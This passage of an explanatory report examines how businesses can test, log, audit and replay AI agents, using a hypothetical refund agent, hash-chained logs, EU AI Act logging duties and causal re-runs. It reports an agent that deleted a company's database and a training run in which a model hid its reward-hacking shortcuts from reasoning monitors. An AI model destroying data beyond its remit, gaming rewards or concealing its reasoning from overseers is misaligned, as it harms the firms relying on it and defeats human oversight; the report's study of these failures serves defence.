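None of these tests is large enough to say much about the refund agent's rare $500,000 error. Suppose an agent completes *n* independent test runs without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *f*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so f ≈ 3/n.

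Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. Drug safety specialists apply it to side effects that did not appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The approximation works for more than about 30 cases. For fewer, the exact formula is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so ten clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. Taneja and Weber (2026) use this formula in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* to criticise letting an agent act alone after ten approved actions.

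| Clean runs | Where that number might come from | Failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A quick trial | 25.9% |
| 130 | Five runs of each of Princeton's 26 customer service tasks | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | The shop's trial | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | One year of refund requests | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | Thirty years of refund requests | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The shop would need about 300,000 runs without the large error to show that it happens no more than once in 100,000 requests. An agent with exactly that error rate would have a 95% chance of making the error at least once in those runs and failing the test. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would need a true error rate of about 1 in 2.8 million.

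A system provider can measure the error rate more easily than a single shop can. With 1,000 such shops as customers, it would handle 10 million requests a year and see about 100 of these errors. A shop that wants to know the rate should ask for the provider's records before planning its own test.

The bound is also easy to misuse. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes the usual way to forecast failures as multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. If the shop used the 0.3% bound from 1,000 clean runs as the failure rate, it would forecast thirty $500,000 errors a year, a loss of $15 million, when the expected loss from that error is $50,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using such upper bounds in later decisions and recommends combining the test results with whatever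 else is known about the risk. For the shop, that could include the provider's records and the limits in the refund tool's code.

### What weakens the bound

The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. If the large error occurs only when a customer's message mentions a product recall, 300,000 test messages about single broken kettles will never trigger it. Testers mostly write tests for problems they have already thought of. Human oversight can also distort the record, and Taneja and Weber point out that an agent's record under supervision gives no upper bound on how often it will fail unsupervised.

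The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a provider writes 300 test requests and runs each one 1,000 times. If the error occurs at random on any request, that counts as 300,000 runs. If the agent gets certain requests wrong every time, like the agent that misread 30 days as 30 working days, the repeats add nothing and the bound is 3/300, or 1%. Mehta's experiment showed that real agents make both kinds of error.

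Finally, the 3/n bound assumes that every failure is detected. If a judge misses 44% of violations at random, as the plain AI judge in *Claw-Eval* did overall, the bound rises to about 5.4/n, and the shop needs about 540,000 clean runs instead of 300,000. If the judge misses one type of violation every time, no number of runs will reveal it. Checking the payment records directly avoids much of this problem for refunds.

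### Retesting after a model change

A clean record applies only to the version that was tested. Strictly speaking, the shop has to start counting again from zero when the supplier replaces the model. It can't run 300,000 tests for every update, so it needs a smaller test that compares the old and new versions on the same tasks.

An average success rate can't show whether an agent got worse at a particular task. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on business tasks. In banking support, its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but it did worse on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those drops were probably due to chance, since each task had only 20 runs, but a firm that relied on one of those tasks would want to check the model's performance on it before switching to the further-trained version.

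Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test to judge whether such changes are more than chance. The tester counts the tasks that the new version solves every time and the old one did not (*b*), and the tasks for which the reverse is true (*c*), and then calculates:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two versions were equally reliable, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. With 30 gains and 12 losses the result is 7.7, so the new version is probably more reliable overall. The shop should still look at the 12 tasks on which the new version did worse.

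*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which sets out a testing method for business agents, recommends turning every failure in live use into a permanent test case. A new version must then pass all *k* attempts at every case that concerns safety or the limits of the agent's authority. For ordinary cases, the firm can accept a lower pass rate, such as 95%. The method also allows an agent to call its tools in a different order, unless the order matters. Permanent test cases are a good way to stop a common mistake from returning, but a weak defence against rare ones. If *k* is ten, an agent that gets a case wrong one time in ten would still pass all ten attempts 35% of the time.

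Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals even if nobody has announced a change. Dated results may also help a shop show a court that it took reasonable care, or persuade an insurer to cover it.

### Limiting the damage instead

An organization that can't measure how often a rare error will happen can still limit the harm the error does. Taneja and Weber, whose company makes controls for agents, sort actions into 33 classes by their likely consequences. An agent that builds up a clean record can be allowed to perform the milder ones alone. The 13 most severe classes need a human's approval however good the record is.

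The $200 limit in the tool's code would not prevent the refund agent's $500,000 error, because an agent that refunds a whole season's orders might make 6,250 separate payments of $80, each under the limit. The shop also needs a limit on the total. It handles about 27 requests a day, so refunds rarely come to much more than $2,200 a day, and a daily limit of $5,000 would seldom block a legitimate refund. If staff notice the problem within a day, the large error costs at most $5,000, and its expected annual cost falls from $50,000 to $500. If the error turned out to be ten times as frequent as the shop believed, the expected cost would still be only $5,000 a year.

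This argument is strong for payments but weaker elsewhere. A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from revealing one customer's address to another or promising something the shop can't deliver. Approvals also take up staff time, and Taneja and Weber warn that people eventually switch off a control that interrupts them too often. The limits must also cover every way the agent could cause the damage, including through stray access tokens like the one in the PocketOS case.

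Still, limits in ordinary code are much easier to test than a model's behaviour. The shop can try a $201 refund and then a 63rd refund of $80 on the same day, and check that the tool blocks both.

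## The Auditable Agents experiments and what a trustworthy log needs

The only first-hand account of what PocketOS's agent did before it deleted the database comes from the founder of the company that lost the data. A record that PocketOS and its suppliers all trusted would have been better evidence. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a record needs and begins by defining three terms. Accountability, the goal, means that someone can determine whether an agent broke a rule and who was responsible. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility.

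"Auditable Agents" claims that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This goes too far for compensation, since a shop can repay an overcharged customer without learning why its agent made the mistake. The claim is more convincing when the shop then tries to recover the money from its supplier, because it has to show whose part of the system failed.

### Five conditions for an audit

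Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions. A refund agent's log could fail on any one of them while doing well on the other four.

| Dimension | Question for the auditor | How the refund agent's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | An entry shows a call to the refund tool but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows two $150 refunds but not the $300 refund that the tool had just blocked |
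| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | The log has no delivery dates, so nobody can check the 30-day return window |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the refund tool but not the employee who started the task |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Anyone with the database password can change an old entry |

The researchers also propose ways to measure each dimension. For actions, one measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and another is the share of necessary details that each entry preserves. A log that lists all 10,000 of the shop's yearly refunds but keeps only one of five necessary details about each scores 100% on the first measure and 20% on the second.

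A check against a rule can have three results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. If a rule depends on a detail that no entry contains, the check is undecidable however many events the shop logs. Suppose the shop has ten rules and three depend on the delivery date. Without that date, an auditor can decide at most seven. The method also works only for rules that a program can check, such as "refunds above $100 need approval", and not for a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

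Each firm has to choose how high its log must score, and the paper gives no guidance on the right thresholds.

### Three experiments

Nian and colleagues sort the available tools by when they apply. Detection happens before deployment. A scan of the refund agent's code might reveal that the refund tool writes no log entries, but it cannot show what the agent will do when it runs. Enforcement happens during a run, when a program checks each action before allowing it and records the decision. Recovery happens afterwards, when an auditor pieces events together from surviving records such as emails and payment statements. The auditor cannot recover details that nobody recorded.

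To test detection, the team ran its own scanner, Agent Audit, on six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that don't check the input they receive from the model. For example, a refund tool with this flaw would pay any amount the model specified.

The scan did not measure what the six projects log. Poor security can undermine a log, because an attacker who controls a tool may be able to falsify its records, but a perfectly secure project could keep no records at all. The 617 findings are also scanner warnings, and only 134 are in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the team scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 warnings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design.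 The six projects may have a lower rate of false alarms, but without knowing that rate, it is hard to accept the team's description of the 617 findings as a lower bound on the problem.

For enforcement, the team tested Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools. Aegis examines the arguments of each tool call, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed record of the call and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. This is negligible because a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. These figures don't include the time a person takes to approve a call.

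Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the team prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, that result cannot rule out a 6% miss rate, even if real attacks resemble the prepared ones. If each of the shop's 10,000 requests a year takes two tool calls, a 1.2% rate would interrupt about 240 legitimate calls. The test is also weak evidence about honest mistakes, because an $80 refund to the wrong customer looks like any other refund. Aegis recorded which agent made each call, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

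The recovery experiment dealt with missing logs. Its method slightly shifts the probabilities of the tokens each agent produces, leaving a faint statistical pattern in the text that differs from agent to agent. An auditor with the right keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. In a test with every agent identifier removed, it was right only 21.5–24.5% of the time, though competing methods were right at most 4.2% of the time.

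Even with the higher figures, the method only identifies who wrote a text. It does not show whether an agent paid a refund, whether the refund broke a rule or whether someone has altered a record. A firm must also set the method up before anything goes wrong, and a shop that rents a model over the internet usually can't control how the model samples its tokens. The researchers did not test the method against someone deliberately trying to erase the pattern.

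The same group built all three tools but has not yet combined them in a full audit of one working agent. For a shop, the most useful result is the 8.3-millisecond delay, because it shows that recording every action need not make the agent too slow.

### A hash chain in three entries

Aegis protects its records with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, changing one digit of the text produces a completely different string, and no one has published a practical way to make two different texts produce the same one. In a chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

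h_i = H(entry_i, h_{i−1})

Suppose the refund agent pays $180 for an $80 kettle. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11, looks up order 4417: kettle, $80 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02:14, refunds $180 to the card on file | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 10:02:16, tells the customer that the refund is on its way | b94a | 2f07 |

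Later, an employee tries to hide the mistake by changing $180 to $80 in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates that entry's hash gets, say, e35d. This doesn't match the b94a stored in entry 3, so the auditor knows that someone has altered the log.

A more careful employee would also replace the hash in entry 2, copy it into entry 3 and recalculate entry 3's hash, which changes from 2f07 to 61c8. The rewritten chain is consistent, and a computer can recalculate millions of entries quickly. To catch this, someone outside the shop needs a copy of the original final hash. If the shop's software sends that hash to its insurer every night, the auditor can compare the insurer's 2f07 with the shop's 61c8.

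Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, a log that allows only additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures. A signature lets an outsider confirm that an entry came from whoever holds a secret key. But if the shop holds the key, it can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original, so even at the top level, protection depends on who controls the key. Signing an old log also doesn't show whether anyone changed it beforehand.

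### Why a chain cannot prove completeness

A hash chain protects only the entries that went into it. Suppose that at 10:02:15 the agent also sent a $150 refund with a stray access token, bypassing the program that writes the log. The log would have no entry for the payment, and all three hashes would still match. The same would happen if the logging program crashed for an hour. An entry can also be wrong when it is written, for example if the refund tool reported success when the bank had rejected the payment.

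A deleted entry is easier to detect than one that was never written. If someone deletes entry 3, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain, but the final hash no longer matches the insurer's copy. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, so that an approval step with a start but no end would stand out. They consider the wider problem unsolved, because an auditor often can't tell whether a phase never happened or happened but wasn't recorded.

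The best way to catch a missing refund is to compare the log with records that the shop doesn't control. If the log shows 27 refunds and the payment company's statement shows 28, one is missing from the log. The shop can also make gaps less likely by allowing money to be sent only through the program that keeps the log. In the PocketOS case, a log of the agent's approved tools might have missed the deletion, but Railway had received the command.

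### Approvals, waivers and sign-offs

Even a complete record of tool calls leaves out decisions people made beforehand. Suppose a manager raises the refund agent's daily limit from $5,000 to $20,000 for the Christmas season, and the agent then refunds hundreds of orders by mistake. The shop could lose up to $20,000 that day instead of $5,000, and an auditor will want to know who accepted the extra risk and why.

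*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording such decisions alongside the technical events. Its audit trail is a time-ordered, tamper-evident record that links each change to the people who authorised it. It includes approvals, waivers (permission to skip a requirement) and attestations (sign-offs confirming that someone has done a check), with the reasons and limits of each. The entry for the Christmas limit would contain the manager's name, the old and new amounts, the reason and the date the exception ends. Signing the authorisation itself would make it harder to dispute.

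The researchers illustrate the need with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which version of the model was live, which instructions and settings it used, who approved its release and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many real organisations, they write, this information is scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and emails.

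Nian and colleagues object that this proposal follows the life of a model, from training to monitoring, and misses what an agent does during a run, such as retries and tool calls. The two approaches work well together, because if every run's log includes the version numbers of the model, instructions, tools and limits in force, an auditor can trace a bad refund to the approval behind it. The instructions need version numbers as much as the model does, since a new instruction contributed to the decline in Anthropic's coding agent.

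### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will require logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that shortlists job applicants would usually be covered, but a refund agent probably would not.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
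|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The Act's "provider" is roughly the system provider. The table draws on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks this year's amendments in the Act's text. Both retention articles set a minimum of six months. The period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it.

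None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is delays in preparing technical standards and national assessment bodies. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A firm that starts selling a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duties for years. It may matter whether replacing the agent's language model counts as a significant design change.

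Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For the other systems it covers, the article requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. It doesn't mention tamper evidence.

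Technical standards should fill in the details. In October 2025 the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted exceptional measures to have the main AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Two of the planned standards deal with logging. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that in June the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had just reached its final draft, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, was still at the enquiry stage, when national members comment. A catalogue entry for the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply.

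Publishing a standard has limited legal effect on its own. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks the standard against the AI Act and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, regulators presume that a firm following the standard complies with the requirements it covers. One AI Act standard has reached this stage. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had cited EN 18286, which covers quality management.

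The European draft on logging offers little to a business that has lost money. It defines traceability as being able to reconstruct how a system was working in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. Its definition of harm covers injury to health and interference with fundamental rights, but covers property damage only where it could lead to one of these, so a $500,000 refund error would not normally count. Where harm is irreversible, the draft would require firms to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Under the Act's minimum, a firm could delete its logs after six months, but English law generally gives a claimant six years to sue for breach of contract or negligence.

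### Who holds the log

Both retention duties cover only logs under the firm's control. If the shop rents its refund agent as an online service, the system provider may hold the record of tool calls, and the model developer may hold the record of which model version answered. The shop has its orders and approvals, and the payment company has the record of where the money went. If the shop sues one of these companies, it may have to ask that company for evidence.

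The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. That requirement doesn't give the deployer a copy of the logs. A shop that deploys an agent has to negotiate for one itself, ideally with a right to receive entries as the agent creates them, because a copy made at the time is much harder to rewrite than one the supplier produces a year later.

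Nian and colleagues have drawn up an "Auditability Card" that a buyer could use in these negotiations. Five of its six questions match the five dimensions, and the other is about what happens when logs are missing. For Aegis, the researchers answer that it has no built-in recovery and depends on outside evidence.

### The costs of keeping records

Storing the records will usually cost less than paying staff to review them. If each run produces 50 kilobytes of text, the shop's 10,000 requests a year take up 500 megabytes, or three gigabytes over six years. Agents that save screenshots need much more space.

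Privacy is a harder problem. A complete log of refund requests contains names, addresses and whatever else customers wrote, but EU data protection law requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and mention redaction and hashed summaries, but do not show that these methods preserve enough evidence for an audit.

The shop could store each customer's message separately and put only its hash in the chain. It could then delete the message without breaking the chain. A hash of something short, such as a phone number, offers little protection, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random value to the message before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the message. But once the message is deleted, the shop can no longer show what the customer asked for,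 so it should delete messages only when a dispute has become unlikely.

Logs can also reveal trade secrets. The system provider's instructions to the model may be the most valuable part of its product, and a full record of a run would include them. Under the AI Act, when another firm turns a provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must usually share technical documentation and known failure modes, but this duty does not override trade secrets. A shop could accept a log that contains only a hash of the instructions, as long as the provider agrees to show the full text to an independent expert if there is a dispute.

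Firms may worry most that their records will help someone prove a case against them. The entry for the Christmas limit could show that a manager ignored a warning. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can order firms whose systems it supervises to explain them and to retain any data it considers necessary, and it can fine firms that refuse. It may use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act, so it presumably could not pass a shop's logs to an angry customer, but courts can also order disclosure.

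A victim who sues for negligence has to prove carelessness, so a careless shop may be better off with no records. That is a good reason to make logging a legal duty, and the AI Act's logging duty won't cover most agents that handle refunds or orders. But a careful shop that deletes its logs as soon as it can will lose its evidence that a spending limit was in place and that someone had tested it, while the payment company will still have proof of the mistaken refund.

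## Replaying a run to find what caused an error

A complete log can show that the refund agent paid $180 for an $80 kettle without showing why. With ordinary software, an engineer would run the same version of the program on the same inputs and watch the mistake happen again. Running a recorded episode again to reproduce it or to test what caused it is called replay. An AI agent may well pay the correct $80 on the second run.

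### Eighty answers to one question

Turning off random sampling doesn't guarantee that a rerun will give the same output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment in which an open Qwen3 model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, which turns off random sampling. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

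The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of calculations for each token, and a tiny difference can change which token it picks when two are almost equally likely.

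The main cause is that a server processes several customers' requests together, in a batch. In a large batch, there are enough sums to keep every core busy adding up whole ones by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines their subtotals. The order of the additions therefore depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can neither see nor control. Many engineers had blamed the processor's many cores, which work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order, but when the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical.

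*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the chips can also change a model's answers. The effect was especially strong in models that reason at length, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

The lab's fix makes the software add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, when the software has to split a sum of 1,000 items, it always uses pieces of up to 256 items, however many cores are free. With the fix, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. Improving one component cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with the ordinary software. The lab had made little effort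 to optimise the speed, so the slowdown could probably be reduced further.

### Who can replay a run exactly

A firm that runs an open model on its own hardware can already use this method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced such an option for SGLang, a program for serving models. The firm can keep random sampling, because computers generate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. The firm has to save the seed of every run. It also has to record its hardware and software versions, because the method does not guarantee the same answer on a different chip.

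A shop that rents its model has much less control. Customers can't set the temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-6 Astra, and a developer's complaint on Google's forum, *About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, reports that Gemini 3.6 ignores the setting too. Even if the shop could set the temperature to zero, the supplier would still decide how to batch its requests. The shop therefore usually can't replay a run exactly without the supplier's help, and the supplier may be the defendant in a dispute.

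### Three ways to run it again

| Method | What the investigator keeps the same | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Everything, including the seed and the order of the arithmetic | Whether the record is complete enough to reproduce the error |
| Replay with recorded tool responses | The information that the tools returned | Whether the agent makes the error again when it sees the same information |
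| Repeated re-runs with one input changed | Everything except one suspected cause | How much that cause raises the error rate |

Exact replay mainly checks whether the log is complete. If the saved inputs and seed produce the $180 refund again, the log probably contains everything that affected the outcome. This doesn't identify the cause, because every possible cause is still present. The investigator must also disconnect the agent from the live payment system, or the replay will send the customer another $180.

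Recorded tool responses avoid that danger. A program intercepts each tool call and returns the response saved from the original run, so the agent sees the order as it was that day even if the database has changed since. This works only if the agent makes the same calls. If the agent looked up order 4417 in the original run but requests the customer's payment history in the new one, there is no saved response to return. Discarding such runs would distort the result, because they may include many of the runs in which the agent avoided the error. It is better to connect the agent to a copy of the database from the day of the incident, which requires the shop to have kept one.

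Engineers can trace some errors without replaying the model. If the log shows that the model requested $80 and the tool paid $180, the fault is in the tool, which is ordinary code that an engineer can test directly. The cause is harder to find when the model itself requested $180.

Even on a deterministic server, one changed run is weak evidence of what caused an error. Suppose an engineer deletes a suspicious instruction, keeps the same seed and sees the agent pay the correct $80. The instruction may still not have caused the error, because deleting any sentence slightly changes the model's scores. The agent might also have paid $80 if the engineer had deleted the shop's opening hours. To find out whether the instruction matters, the investigator needs many runs with it and many without it.

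### Drawing up a list of suspects

An agent's input may contain dozens of instructions, documents and tool responses, and testing each of them over thousands of runs would be expensive. A provenance graph can reduce the number that need testing. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, defines it as a map of a run with two types of node. Evidence units are pieces of information, such as the customer's message or the order record. Execution units are events, such as a tool call or a reasoning step. Labelled links record how the nodes relate, for example that a tool call produced a certain result.

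The survey separates what influenced an agent's action from what supports it. The order record supports a refund of $80. An instruction to "settle every complaint in your first reply" may have led the agent to add $100, but it doesn't justify the extra payment. A false note in an agent's memory can also cause an action without supporting it. An auditor checking whether the refund was correct should look for support, while a court deciding what caused the loss is interested in influence.

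A graph is useful for ruling out causes. A document that the agent retrieved after it sent the refund cannot have caused the refund. The graph is less useful for choosing between items the model received together, since any of them could have affected the next token. A link from the instruction to the refund shows only that the instruction was in the model's input when it produced the refund request.

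It is also unclear how accurate these graphs are. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that covers the whole chain of provenance. Existing benchmarks test parts of it, such as whether a source supports a claim or which step of a run went wrong. A company selling software that reconstructs the full chain would therefore struggle to tell a court how often the software is wrong. Wang and colleagues may have missed a suitable benchmark, because they built the catalogue by following citations from 15 works. They also rated the benchmarks themselves, without an independent second rater.

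The survey recommends noting how each record was produced. This would help in a dispute, because a link that software logged during the run deserves more trust than one that a language model inferred a month later.

### Thirty errors against ten

Suppose the system provider added the instruction about first replies in a recent update, and the shop suspects that the instruction caused the $180 refund. An expert restores the same model version and a copy of that day's database, then sends the customer's original message to the agent 1,000 times with the instruction and 1,000 times without it. The agent overpays in 30 of the runs with the instruction and 10 of the runs without it.

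About 10 of the 30 errors would have been expected anyway, so the instruction accounts for the other 20:

Share due to the instruction = (30 − 10) / 30 = 2/3

If nothing else distinguishes the original run from the re-runs, the probability that the instruction caused the $180 refund is about 67%. The civil standard of "more likely than not" requires more than 50%, so the shop would meet it on this point. In general, with an error rate of *p₁* with the suspected cause and *p₀* without it, the share is:

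(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

This exceeds one half only if the suspected cause more than doubles the error rate.

The calculation assumes that the re-runs used the same model version as the original run. If the supplier has since replaced the model, the expert is measuring a different agent. A supplier may withdraw a model long before the six-year limit for suing runs out, so the shop should arrange the re-runs soon after the incident. The environment must also match. For example, if the database copy is missing a note about the customer's earlier complaint, both error rates could be wrong.

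The figure of two thirds also assumes that the instruction never prevents an overpayment. That may be false, because telling the agent to finish quickly might sometimes stop it from reasoning its way to a larger refund. The expert would see 30 errors with the instruction and 10 without it in both of the following cases.

| Runs out of 1,000 in which the agent would overpay | If the instruction never prevents an error | If it prevents ten errors |
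|---|---|---|
| With or without the instruction | 10 | 0 |
| Only with the instruction | 20 | 30 |
| Only without the instruction | 0 | 10 |
| Share of the 30 errors due to the instruction | 67% | 100% |

If the assumption fails, the true share is higher than two thirds, which helps the shop. For the same reason, a weak result doesn't clear the provider. With 15 errors against 10, the shop would fail to prove its case, but the true share could be anywhere from one third to 100%.

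Chance is a bigger problem for the shop. With only 30 and 10 errors to compare, the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 32% to 84%, which spans the legal threshold of 50%. If the error rates stayed the same, about 3,100 runs of each version would raise the lower end to 50%. At 10 cents a run, that would cost $620, which is far too much for a $100 overpayment but trivial in a dispute over $500,000. A civil court doesn't require 95% confidence, and the best estimate would still be 67%, but the provider's lawyers would certainly use the interval to dispute it.

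Rare errors may be easier to investigate afterwards than to find in advance. Testing for the $500,000 error would take about 300,000 runs, but once it has happened, the expert can re-run the exact request that triggered it. If a message about a product recall makes the agent refund the whole season's orders in 5% of runs, a few hundred re-runs will produce plenty of examples.

### Would 67% persuade a court?

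The provider could object that 67% describes a group of runs, not the one that cost the shop money. Suppose 1,000 identical shops handled the same message and 30 of them overpaid. Each of the 30 could show a probability of 67% and meet the standard, so the provider might have to pay for all 30 errors when its instruction caused only 20. If the instruction had instead raised the number of errors from 20 to 30, each shop could show only 33%. The provider would then pay nothing for the ten errors it caused, unless a special rule on multiple causes applied.

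This objection applies to all statistical evidence, and re-runs are better than most. A study of a drug's side effects compares people who took the drug with different people who did not, whereas the expert here can compare the same agent, handling the same message from the same customer, with and without one sentence, which is about as close to the but-for test as statistics can come. The expert can also include in the re-runs any details from the log that make the original run unusual.

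In practice, each side might run its own tests and show the court only the favourable ones. The provider could try ten ways of rewording the instructions and report only the one that changed the number of errors least. To prevent this, the parties could agree in advance on the number of runs, the exact change and what counts as an error. They should also include a control, in which the expert removes an unrelated sentence instead. If the errors fall from 30 to 10 in that test too, the drop is not specific to the suspected instruction.

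In a negligence claim, the shop would also have to prove that adding the instruction was careless, and the provider could reply that it had tested the update thoroughly. If the shop had written the instruction itself, the same re-runs would help the provider.

### The agent's own explanation

Asking the agent why it paid $180 is much easier than replaying the run, but the answer adds little to the log. PocketOS's founder asked the agent that deleted the company's database for this kind of explanation. Such an answer may be fluent and apologetic, but a different model given the same log could confess just as convincingly to something it never did.

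Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This is better evidence because the text partly shapes the model's later output, but it can leave out what actually drove the decision. Anthropic writes on its alignment research blog that it treats such reasoning cautiously when investigating harmful behaviour, and cites studies from 2023 and 2025 on why it may be unfaithful. Its investigators want to know whether a model missed the harm or recognised it and went ahead, because the two cases need different safeguards. To tell them apart, they also consider what alternatives the model had, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs or when they altered part of the set-up.

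Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a good mark without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in the forum thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that penalising the reasoning caused the change.

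These figures come from one small run and may not carry over to a refund agent, but they can show how much an auditor should infer when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent took one. If the agent fails to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it takes, the probability falls to about 10%. If it fails to mention 36.4%, the probability falls only to about 27%. Both results assume that the agent never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. The auditor usually doesn't know which rate applies, because the supplier knows how it trained the model but the shop doesn't.

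Written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. Pachocki and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute reports a similar trend from its own testing (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

An agent's explanation is still useful for choosing what to test. If the refund agent wrote "I should settle this in one reply, so I'll add $100" before it paid, the shop has a good reason to begin by re-running the case without the instruction to settle in one reply. If the error rate stays the same, the shop should look for another cause, however plausible the explanation sounded.

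## Quoine v B2C2 and contracts that software makes

Even when both sides agree on what a program did and why, they may disagree about whether to honour the deal it made. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered two programs that had worked as designed and traded at an absurd price. As far as the judges knew, no court had yet applied the law of mistake to trades between algorithms.

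### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

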